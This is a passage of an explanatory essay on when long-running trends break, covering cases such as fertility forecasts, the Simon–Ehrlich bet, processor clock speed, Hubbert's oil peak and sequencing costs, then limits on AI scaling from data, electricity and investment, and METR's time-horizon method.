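South Korea's own statisticians struggled to predict when the decline in the fertility rate would end. In 2021 they forecast that the rate would bottom out at 0.7 in 2024 and then rise. Two years later, with the rate still dropping, they replaced that forecast with a further fall to 0.65 in 2025, as The Japan Times (2023) reported. But the rate hit its low of 0.72 in 2023 and rose to 0.75 in 2024, so the 2021 forecast was nearly right. Even Scott Alexander, who mocks the UN's projections in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, allows that South Korea's decline may have flattened. One small rise doesn't establish a recovery or vindicate the projections of one made since 2010.

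In this case the expected obstacle mostly didn't exist, so nobody had to solve or bypass it. How much the error mattered depends on what was being forecast. South Korea's parliamentary budget office assumed no rebound in fertility and still projected a population only 5% smaller in 2040 than in 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'... "Youth Population Halved by 2040"*. But it projected half as many children under 15. A government could have used a bad fertility forecast to plan its total housing supply for 20 years without much harm, but it would have built far too many primary schools within a few years.

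### Metal prices

The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would keep making raw materials cheaper. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich thought a growing population would make them scarce. Simon invited Ehrlich to choose any materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, from September 1980 to September 1990. If their combined price rose after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would pay Simon.

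The price of the five metals fell by 36%, according to *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020), and Ehrlich posted a cheque. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by about 20%. Nickel and chromium fell only slightly, and Our World in Data notes that both would have been more expensive than in 1980 if the bet had ended a year earlier.

Ingenuity explains part of the bet's result. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes the fall in copper's price to a new way of extracting it. But Ehrlich also chose a bad time to start, because commodity prices were at a cyclical peak in the late 1970s, as *The Economist* pointed out in a passage quoted in Weeks Population (2011).

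Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tested how much the timing mattered by running the same bet over all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. They concluded that Simon had been lucky, according to a summary in *Sex, Drugs and Economics* (2021). Pooley and Tupy extended the data to 2019, left out the war years, and found that Simon would have won 69.9% of the time. Leaving out wars favours Simon if wars make metals expensive, and somebody offering the bet in 1910 couldn't have excluded them. Both results are less solid than the number of periods suggests, because neighbouring ten-year periods share nine years of prices and a century of data contains only about ten separate tests.

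The random walk model that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs shows why the decade mattered so much. Suppose metal prices fall by an average of 1% a year, with a volatility of 15%. Over ten years the expected fall is about 10%, but the typical random movement is 15% × √10, or about 47%, so Simon would win only 58% of such bets. Solar panel prices had about the same volatility but fell by about 10% a year, so the same bet on them would win about 98% of the time. A single ten-year result is good evidence about a trend only if the trend is strong compared with the yearly volatility.

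Over the whole period since 1900, there may have been hardly any price trend to bet on. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data found that after inflation the five metals cost about as much in 2022 as in 1900, according to Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*. Pooley and Tupy report that the metals' "time price", the amount of work needed to buy them, fell by 87% between 1900 and 2019. The time price falls when wages rise, even if the metals get no cheaper. If inflation-adjusted prices stayed constant, an 87% fall would require an hour's pay to buy nearly eight times as much as it did in 1900. Rising wages probably account for most of the fall that Pooley and Tupy measured.

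Scarcity put upward pressure on prices, but miners and manufacturers largely offset it, so metals did not become much more expensive over a century of enormous growth in demand. That is impressive, but weaker than Simon's claim that metals would keep getting cheaper. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner argues that the bet was really about what commodity prices implied for the economy and the environment, which both men cared about more than the prices themselves. Metal prices are a reasonable guide to whether manufacturers are running short of tin, but they reveal very little about polluted rivers or lost forests, because the people who buy the metal usually don't pay for that damage.

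## Which trends broke, and who saw it coming?

Transistor counts kept rising despite the obstacles that engineers named. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose just as dependably until about 2003, then almost completely stopped rising. Anyone who had learned to ignore warnings because the predictions about lithography failed would have been badly wrong about clock speed.

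### Processor clock speed

For decades, chipmakers made processors faster by making transistors smaller. Robert Dennard worked out in 1974 why this didn't also make them hotter. A chip's power use is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where capacitance measures how much charge the circuits have to move at each step. Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, works through one generation of chips, in which engineers shrink every dimension by 30%. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, and frequency can rise by 43%. If the voltage falls by 30% too, the same circuit uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or about half as much power. It also takes up half the area, so the heat from each square centimetre stays the same. This is Dennard scaling. If the voltage doesn't fall, the circuit uses as much power as before in half the space, and the heat per square centimetre doubles.

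Shekhar Borkar, who led circuit research at Intel, found that designers had doubled chips' clock frequency every generation, or every two to three years. They had used faster transistors and also reduced the work done in each clock cycle. If these trends continued, the successor to a 100-watt chip from 1999 would use about 2,000 watts in 2010, or 10,000 if voltages stopped falling. Some chips already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate. Borkar concluded that power would be the main limit on performance.

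Intel kept pursuing higher speeds anyway. One of its executives had forecast 10 gigahertz by 2011, and in 2000 the company introduced NetBurst, a design meant to keep clock speeds rising. According to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, early samples of a later chip, Tejas, used about 150 watts at only 2.8 gigahertz, and Intel confirmed in May 2004 it had cancelled its next single-core processors. Computer Atlas describes Tejas as a 10-gigahertz chip and says clock speeds have stayed around 3 to 5 gigahertz since. If speeds had kept doubling every two and a half years from 2 gigahertz in 2001, they would now be around 2,000 gigahertz.

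Voltage was the part of Dennard scaling that failed. A transistor is a switch that turns on at a certain threshold voltage, but it leaks a little current even when it is off. If engineers lower a chip's supply voltage much without also lowering the threshold, the transistors become slow. By Borkar's figures, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts makes a hot chip leak ten times as much. That ratio depends on the thermal voltage, which is set by temperature and doesn't fall when transistors get smaller. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltages had almost stopped falling by the 130-nanometre generation, in the early 2000s. They add that Dennard's own paper had pointed out the problem.

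A second obstacle arrived at about the same time. The insulating layer inside each transistor leaked badly once it was less than about seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Chipmakers solved the leakage in 2007 with a different insulating material, and transistors kept shrinking. Clock speeds didn't recover, because the new material didn't change the thermal voltage.

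Dennard identified the mechanism 30 years early, and Borkar named power as the limit five years before Intel gave up on Tejas. But Borkar thought engineers could keep power near 100 watts by making chips smaller and continuing to lower the voltage. He warned that this would increase leakage, yet his projections still had frequency doubling. He was right about the obstacle and roughly when it would arrive, but too optimistic about how well these measures would work.

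Buyers still wanted faster computers, so from 2005 Intel and its rival AMD sold desktop chips with two processors, or cores, and later chips had many more. Extra cores speed up only the work that programmers can divide between them, so they only partly got around the limit on clock speed. A forecast of calculations per chip would have done much better than a forecast of clock speed, which failed completely.

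### Air speed

The official speed record for aircraft rose from about 41 km/h in 1906 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane set the record that still stands. By 1976, according to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the third or fourth generation of engine had reached its limits, and no country had enough economic reason to develop another.

Between 1945 and 1976, the airspeed record doubled about every 17 years. Extending that trend to 2026 gives about 28,000 km/h, fast enough to orbit the Earth. An aircraft going any faster would have to push itself downwards to stay in the atmosphere, so anybody could have calculated this trend's ceiling.

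Heat becomes a problem much sooner. When a plane brings the air in front of it to a stop, the air's temperature (measured from absolute zero) rises by a factor of 1 + M²/5, where M is the plane's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At 3,500 km/h, high-altitude air heats up from about −56°C to around 415°C, which is too hot for ordinary aluminium. At twice that speed, the formula gives about 1,800°C, which is hot enough to melt steel.

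Even so, a plane had already flown that fast. In 1967 the X-15, an experimental rocket plane that a bomber carried into the air, reached about 7,270 km/h, though its engine ran for only a minute or two. The heat made fast flight expensive and brief, but not impossible. Scott Alexander suggests that a smart engineer could have calculated the last engine's limit and a smart economist could have predicted that nobody would pay for the next one. The economist's prediction would have mattered more. But Alexander doesn't name anyone who did either in advance, and governments' loss of interest is much easier to see 50 years later.

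### World population

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in *Science* under which the world's population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted it to 24 population estimates covering nearly 2,000 years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Unlike in exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, because each doubling takes about half the time left until the final date. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before that date. The doubling time was 33 years in 1960 and would be five and a half in 2016. The reasoning was that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at keeping itself alive and grows faster.

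The date was partly a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) had already reported that von Foerster didn't really expect infinitely many people. But the formula made real predictions for the decades before then.

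| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

For more than 30 years the formula's population predictions were, if anything, too low. Umpleby checked them in a 1987 *Science* paper titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms finds that they were still too low in 1994, halfway between the original paper and its predicted doomsday.

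By then the trend had been broken for a quarter of a century. According to the UN report *The World at Six Billion*, population growth peaked at 2.04% a year in the late 1960s and had slowed to about 1.3% by the end of the century, while the formula required about 3.6% by 1999. The total stayed on schedule for so long because the population had started above the curve and was still growing fast. Someone who checked only the total would have noticed the break about 25 years later than someone who checked the growth rate.

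Cohen's explanation is that people chose to have fewer children, which the equation didn't allow for. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster's paper did argue that society would have to control its own growth, and calculated that this meant cutting the birth rate by about half. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) therefore argues that critics of the failed date have misunderstood the paper. That defense is fair to von Foerster, but it doesn't make the formula any better for forecasting.

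Demographers doubted the formula from the start. One of them, Ansley Coale, wrote to *Science* about it in 1961, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. The UN had already made a better forecast in 1958, when it projected 6.28 billion people for 2000. That was off by less than 4%, while the formula was more than 10% too high. Our World in Data finds that most of the UN's past projections of world population were within 1% to 2% of the latest estimates, so the UN has predicted world population far better than fertility in rich countries.

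A calculation possible in 1960 would also have shown that the formula eventually predicts impossible growth. Even if nobody died, a population couldn't grow faster than its birth rate, and the highest national birth rates on record are around 55 per 1,000 people a year, or 5.5%. The formula's growth rate passes that in 2009. The last 17 years of the curve were therefore never possible, though this doesn't explain why growth slowed in the 1960s.

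However, the pattern in the old data was real. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) reanalysed population data up to 2023 and found this kind of growth from about 1700, along a curve that reaches infinity in 2030. So the trend had lasted about 260 years when von Foerster and his colleagues described it, and it broke within the next ten.

### American oil

The Shell geologist M. King Hubbert made the best-known successful prediction that a trend would end. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) starts from the fact that oil companies can't produce more oil than there is. On a graph of yearly production, the area under the curve is the total produced, so an estimate of the recoverable total limits the possible curves.

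By the start of 1956 the United States had produced about 52.5 billion barrels of oil, half of them in the previous 16 years. Hubbert estimated that the country would eventually produce 150 billion. Output was still rising, and some of the remaining oil would be produced during a long decline as the fields emptied, so he thought output would have to peak in about 1965. When he repeated the exercise with 200 billion barrels, a third more, the peak came only five years later, in about 1970.

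*Twin Peaks* (Tomain, 2019) reports that US oil output peaked in 1970, at just over 9.6 million barrels a day. The year matched the more generous of Hubbert's two estimates. But *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, by the energy researcher Vaclav Smil in IEEE Spectrum, reports that output at the peak was nearly 20% above Hubbert's forecast, and by 2000 it was 2.3 times as high as his declining curve implied.

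Hubbert had considered the objection that better techniques would recover more oil. Companies were then recovering only about a third of the oil in the ground. He expected improvements to come too slowly to change the date of the peak, but thought they would probably make the decline less steep. He was right about both, although he underestimated how much slower the decline would be.

Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, and got oil out of shale that older wells couldn't exploit. American output has risen since 2009, and by about 2018 it had passed the 1970 record. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* stresses that the forecast had assumed the technology and the estimate of the total available at the time. That is a reasonable defence of Hubbert, but it means his ceiling depended on existing technology,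 more like the lens sizes in the 1977 lithography forecast than a physical limit such as the speed of light.

Hubbert knew that a new method could revive a declining oil industry, and his own paper described an example in Illinois. After an early boom, the state's output declined for about 25 years because prospectors had already found the fields they could locate from surface rocks. In 1937 they began searching with seismographs, and by 1940 production had reached a second peak, considerably larger than the first. Hubbert even expected a third cycle in Illinois, but his national curve had only one peak.

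The bypass still took nearly 50 years to bring output back to its old level. An American official who planned in 1970 for falling domestic production would have been right for an entire career, even though somebody did eventually find a way around the shortage.

Hubbert did worse with the world. He expected global output to peak in about 2000, but Science News reports that output in 2014 was above his forecast, at over 30 billion barrels a year. The inputs to this forecast were visibly weaker. Hubbert had to raise an earlier estimate of the Middle East's recoverable oil from 155 billion barrels to 375 billion, which he called a rough order-of-magnitude figure. A limit calculated from an estimate that has just more than doubled doesn't deserve much confidence.

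### The cost of reading a genome

Trends can also break by speeding up, as the fall in DNA sequencing costs did. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked these costs at the centres it funds. Until late 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, the standard method since the 1970s, and costs fell at roughly the pace of Moore's law. The figures from January 2008 onward come from a new generation of machines, which read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once.

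Reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. It cost about $3 million in January 2008, $750,000 later that year, and $500 in 2022. A forecast that the cost would halve every two years from 2001, as Moore's law would suggest, would have put it at about $74,000 in 2022, nearly 150 times the actual cost.

Part of the improvement comes from a change in the task. NHGRI's later figures are for reading a genome with an existing reference genome to compare it with, which is easier than assembling one from scratch. They also leave out much of the work of checking and interpreting the results. But these changes can't account for most of a 150-fold difference.

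Some people expected a sudden drop in sequencing costs. The institute had been funding research towards a $1,000 genome since 2004, and its researchers could see the new machines being developed. A forecaster who had only the cost data from 2001 to 2007 could not have predicted the drop, because those data reflected Sanger sequencing and not the machines that would replace it. After about 2012 costs fell more slowly, so anyone who extended the trend from the fastest years would have predicted costs that were too low.

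### Can anything separate the lasting trends from the broken ones?

The table compares these five cases with three trends that continued past the obstacles experts had named. It leaves out metal prices, which had almost no trend after adjusting for inflation.

| Trend | What drove it | Calculable limit | Continued demand | Effort per gain | Record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor counts: continued | Several kinds of improvement | Yes, for each way of printing | Yes | Rising | 12 years |
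| Solar installations: continued until 2025 | Cheaper panels and policy | None nearby | Yes | Falling | About 40 years of price data |
| Falling birth rates: continued | Many social changes | Zero, still far away | Yes, for small families | No clear measure | Decades |
| Clock speed: stopped about 2004 | Two, both limited by heat | Yes | Yes | Rising | About 30 years |
| Air speed: stopped in 1976 | A series of engine types | Yes, for each engine | No | Rising | 70 years |
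| Population formula: failed from the late 1960s | Mainly falling death rates | Yes | No, people wanted fewer children | No clear measure | 260 years |
| American oil: fell after 1970, later recovered | New fields | Only for existing methods | Yes | Probably rising | 110 years |
| Sequencing cost: fell faster from 2008 | One method, then another | None nearby | Yes | No clear measure | 6 years |

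The length of a trend's record does little to predict which of these trends broke. The population trend was the oldest, and it broke almost as soon as somebody published a formula for it. Under the Lindy rule, a 260-year-old trend has only about a 4% chance of ending in the next ten years. One such failure doesn't refute the rule, but this trend broke despite its long record because what people wanted changed.

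Rising effort also doesn't distinguish the trends that broke from those that continued. Each gain in transistor counts took more research than the last, yet the counts kept growing. Higher costs are a warning sign only if funders are likely to stop paying, as governments did with fast aircraft.

Having many drivers makes a trend more likely to last if different things limit them. Clock speed rose because of faster transistors and shorter processing steps, but both made chips hotter, so heat was enough to stop both. A forecaster who counts a trend's drivers should also ask what limits they share.

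Both groups include calculable limits, but the source of the numbers matters. Physics sets the thermal voltage, and engineers can change it only by cooling the chip. Hubbert's total for recoverable oil and the maximum lens size of 1977 described what their industries could do at the time. Heat also limited clock speed itself, while the wavelength of light limited only one way of printing transistors.

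Demand seems to be the most informative marker, although some trends broke while demand continued. Computer buyers and oil companies still wanted more after their trends stopped, and they eventually got it from extra cores and shale. When governments stopped wanting faster planes and parents stopped wanting large families, nothing replaced what had driven those trends. So continued demand may be better at predicting whether people will find a bypass than whether a trend will stop. It doesn't predict how long the bypass will take. The first desktop chips with two cores took about a year, while oil took nearly 50 years.

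These rules come from only eight cases, and it is easy to find a marker that fits when you know how the cases turned out. A useless marker, one that matches each outcome only by chance, like a coin toss, would still sort at least seven of the eight cases correctly, in one direction or the other, about 7% of the time. With five such markers, the chance that at least one does this well is about 30%. The real chance of being fooled is higher, because several entries in the table are matters of judgement, and someone who knows the outcome can easily decide them in favour of a preferred rule.

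The famous cases are also a skewed sample. People remember Hubbert because he got the date right, but forecasters have been predicting the end of oil for a century. IEEE Spectrum mentions Kenneth Deffeyes, who predicted that world oil production would peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005. By 2018 the world was producing nearly 14% more oil than in that year. If enough people name different dates, somebody will be right, and that person's method will look better than it was. Trends that faded without a bold forecast rarely appear in essays on forecasting.

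A fairer test would start with a list of trends chosen without regard to how they ended. People who didn't know the outcomes would then judge each marker using only documents from before a set date. Farmer and Lafond's cost data would be a good first source if the testers put back the 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement.

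## Did limits on data, computing power and electricity slow AI?

The text on the internet, like American oil in 1956, is a finite stock that an industry is using up at a growing rate. Developers build language models mainly by pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Larger models need more text, so it should be possible to calculate when the supply will run out.

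The best-known calculation is by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 revision, which has the same title, moved the central estimate to 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032.

The main change was that the estimated stock rose from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. A token is a piece of text averaging about 0.8 English words. The first version assumed that about half of all good training text came from books, papers and similar sources. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages worked better than those sources, and that a model could learn from the same text several times with little loss.

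The new estimate starts with Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. The full calculation gives a median of 510 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to use, and that reusing it is equivalent to having up to five times as much.

The largest training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, they would grow from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. The estimated stock has a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, but a tenfold difference in supply changes the date when training sets would reach that limit by only 2.6 years.

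Developers' choices affect the date about as much. A small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run than a large one of similar ability, so companies often "overtrain" their models. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025. Hiring writers wouldn't help much, because ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

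### Was pretraining finished in 2024?

In late 2024, news reports said that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped. That December, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the AI conference NeurIPS that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. His reason was that computing power was still growing but "we have but one internet". He compared text to a fossil fuel and expected AI agents and generated data to come next.

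The public evidence for a slowdown was weak, because the models that people could examine hadn't been trained with much more computing power than earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, took only about twice as many. Outsiders couldn't have told whether the method had stopped working or developers just hadn't done much larger training runs.

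Three other uses of computing power then became more important. One is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. People have to supply the problems and a way to check the answers, but they don't have to write out the solutions.

Models can also generate text for other models to learn from. OpenAI's systems were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Training repeatedly on unchecked output makes a model's writing more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduces the problem. Generated data works best where a computer can discard the mistakes. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated data.

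Finally, developers let models use more computation when answering, usually by having them reason at length before they reply. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) uses the resulting jump in maths scores to argue that people who extrapolate from AI's current abilities tend to expect too little. Erdil thinks past trends are a good guide to how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already partly do, but a poor guide to tasks it can't do at all. For example, a 2016 table of what AI could do didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

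In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that pretraining, reinforcement learning, answer-time computation and the software that turns models into agents were all still producing gains in October 2026. Scores on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

The 2022 prediction was wrong for much the same reason as the 1977 limit on printing chips. The reasoning was sound, but the numbers were based on what developers were doing at the time.

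It's too early to judge the 2024 revision. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. By the usual rule for balancing a model's size against its data, a run that large needs about 40 trillion tokens, or a seventh of the estimated stock. An overtrained model would use more, and developers rarely publish how many tokens they use.

Better use of web pages has therefore postponed the shortage, and developers had a partial workaround before it arrived. Villalobos and colleagues had expected developers to put far more money into alternatives as text became scarce, and expected some of these to succeed. They also calculated that enlarging models on a fixed stock of text could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computation before levelling off. The workaround is most reliable in subjects like mathematics and programming,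 where computers can check the answers. It is less clear how well it works for running a company or giving legal advice.

### How large could training runs get by 2030?

The alternatives to human text all use a lot of computing power, so progress now depends even more on chips, electricity and money. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030.

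| Limit | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Electricity at a single site | 500 to 15,000 |
| Electricity at many American sites linked together | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data, including images and video | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Communication delay | 150,000 to 5 million |

Communication delay limits how much useful training fits into a few months, because a model's layers have to run one after another and signals take time to pass between chips. A developer can process more text in parallel, but beyond a certain point this adds little.

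Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. That would continue the existing growth of about fourfold a year, and electricity would probably be the first input to run short. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,000 chips, each needing 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger than Llama's. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. The run would therefore need only about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. No existing American power station could supply much more than that.

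More recent figures come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and *AI data centers* and, for electricity, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

| Quantity | Recent growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5-fold | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the largest data center | 3.3-fold | Epoch AI |
| Electrical capacity of the largest data center | 2.3-fold | Epoch AI |
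| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | Epoch AI |
| Electricity used by AI data centers, 2025 | 1.5-fold | IEA |

Growth in new computing power has slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they aren't statistically significant.

These rates are fast enough for the 2030 estimate. Grok 4's run was about 25 times the size of GPT-4's, so reaching 10,000 times GPT-4's size by the end of 2030 requires roughly threefold growth a year. Epoch AI also lists planned data centers, including a Meta site due in January 2028 with the computing power of 3.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. If Meta used the whole site for six months at 40% of its peak speed, the run would be about 2,300 times the size of GPT-4's. Two more doublings, which take 14 months at the present pace, would let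 a single site handle a run close to 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. However, companies may finish these sites late and are unlikely to devote a whole site to one model.

Forecasts for electricity disagree much more. In 2024 Epoch expected American data centers to have about 30 GW available for AI in 2030. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says they could need 100 GW if the current trend continues. Using 100 GW constantly would consume 876 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA projects that all the world's data centers, including those not used for AI, will consume 950 terawatt-hours in 2030.

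The IEA expects electricity use by AI data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. It thinks equipment shortages make faster growth less likely in the near term. The IEA's solar scenarios were far too low for years, but its projection for data centers was about right in 2025. One accurate year is too little evidence to choose between its forecast and one that assumes growth continues at the 2025 rate, and the two differ much more in 2030 than they did in 2025.

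### How long can spending keep growing?

Electricity supply can grow for a long time if companies keep paying for it, but spending can't grow faster than the world economy forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI also reports that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies has been growing by about 70% a year.

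Suppose AI investment is 1% of world output at the end of 2026, and the world economy grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. Then

years to reach a given share = ln(share / 1%) / ln((1 + growth in AI investment) / 1.05)

| Share of world output | Investment grows 35% a year | Grows 70% a year | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2029 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 5% | 2033 | 2030 | 2029 |
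| 10% | 2036 | 2031 | 2030 |
| 100% | 2045 | 2036 | 2034 |

Investors would stop long before the hard limit in the last row. At 70% growth, AI would take a quarter of world output in 2033, about the share the world now spends on all investment. Halving the starting share would delay every date in that column by less than 18 months.

Leading developers can put off this problem for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI makes the whole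 economy grow much faster.

### Will an input run short before 2030?

The best argument for an earlier slowdown is that developers' total computing power limits all the remaining drivers of progress. Reinforcement learning has limited room left to grow faster than that total, and answer-time reasoning and generated data draw on it too. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* adds that natural text will run out at around the time spending growth slows, and that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. In that case, repeating the scaling of the first six years or so after ChatGPT's release could take 20 to 25 years.

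The IEA reports that grid connections and gas turbines are already scarce, and it expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. It also says communities are increasingly resisting new data centers. According to a market monitor that Ostrovsky cites, wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and data centers accounted for up to a quarter of that rise. When a town refuses a data center, the company usually builds it elsewhere. Opposition would slow AI much more if it spread to most of the places with spare power, or led to national limits.

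Serving customers also uses chips that AI companies could otherwise use for training and experiments. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it grows 3.4-fold. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic tightened its subscribers' usage limits at busy times and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora. But this shortage comes from unusually fast growth in demand, and the resulting revenue helps pay for more chips.

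People who expect growth to continue reply that companies can solve most of these shortages with money. Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford expensive power. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days. If data centers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, by partly shutting down when demand peaks, the American grid would have room for another 76 GW. However, the IEA finds that on-site gas plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data center uses, and turbines are in short supply, so on-site gas may not be faster for the whole industry.

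Construction has sped up too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger data centers would take longer to build, and gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion site, which is now due in January 2028.

Money is the more important test, because the five technology companies' operating cash flow has been growing by only 23% a year. On that trend, their capital spending was due to exceed their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Lenders have so far been willing to cover such gaps. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors lent $4.5 billion of this at 8.5% interest without a guarantee from a larger company.

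But Google and the chip designer Broadcom, which both profit from the project, agreed to cover part of the losses on most of the debt. These loans show that AI companies can raise tens of billions of dollars while their revenue is growing fast. They are much weaker evidence that anyone would lend trillions, or would keep lending after a year of disappointing sales. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects growth to continue until the end of the decade, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

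The world's AI computing power would keep growing even if investment stayed flat. Suppose it has just tripled in a year, investment then stops growing, chips give 30% more computing power per dollar each year, and none wear out. Computing power would grow by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third. If the growth of AI's time horizon stays proportional to the growth of computing power, as Whitfill and his co-authors found, then by the second year the time horizon would take a little over twice as long to double as before. Faster research by AI systems could offset some of that delay, but running more experiments would also take more of the same chips.

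## Does unreliable work on messy tasks undermine the AI capability trend?

Longer time horizons matter only if AI systems can also do real work of that length. METR tests them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. Most jobs are less clearly defined and involve other people, and AI systems often fail at them. A sceptic can therefore accept every data point on METR's graph and still doubt that the trend shows when AI will be able to do a researcher's job.

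### How METR measures a time horizon

To set the length of a task, METR averages the times of the experts who succeed at it. AI systems then attempt each task, usually six times. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve that describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It has the same shape as the S-curves that forecasters fit to trends, but time horizons can grow forever without contradicting it. The formula is

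log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, α is the ability of the AI system, and β is how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The odds are even at the 50% time horizon and four to one at the 80% horizon.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of four hours, and β is 0.7, which means that doubling a task's length halves the odds.

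| Time a human expert needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

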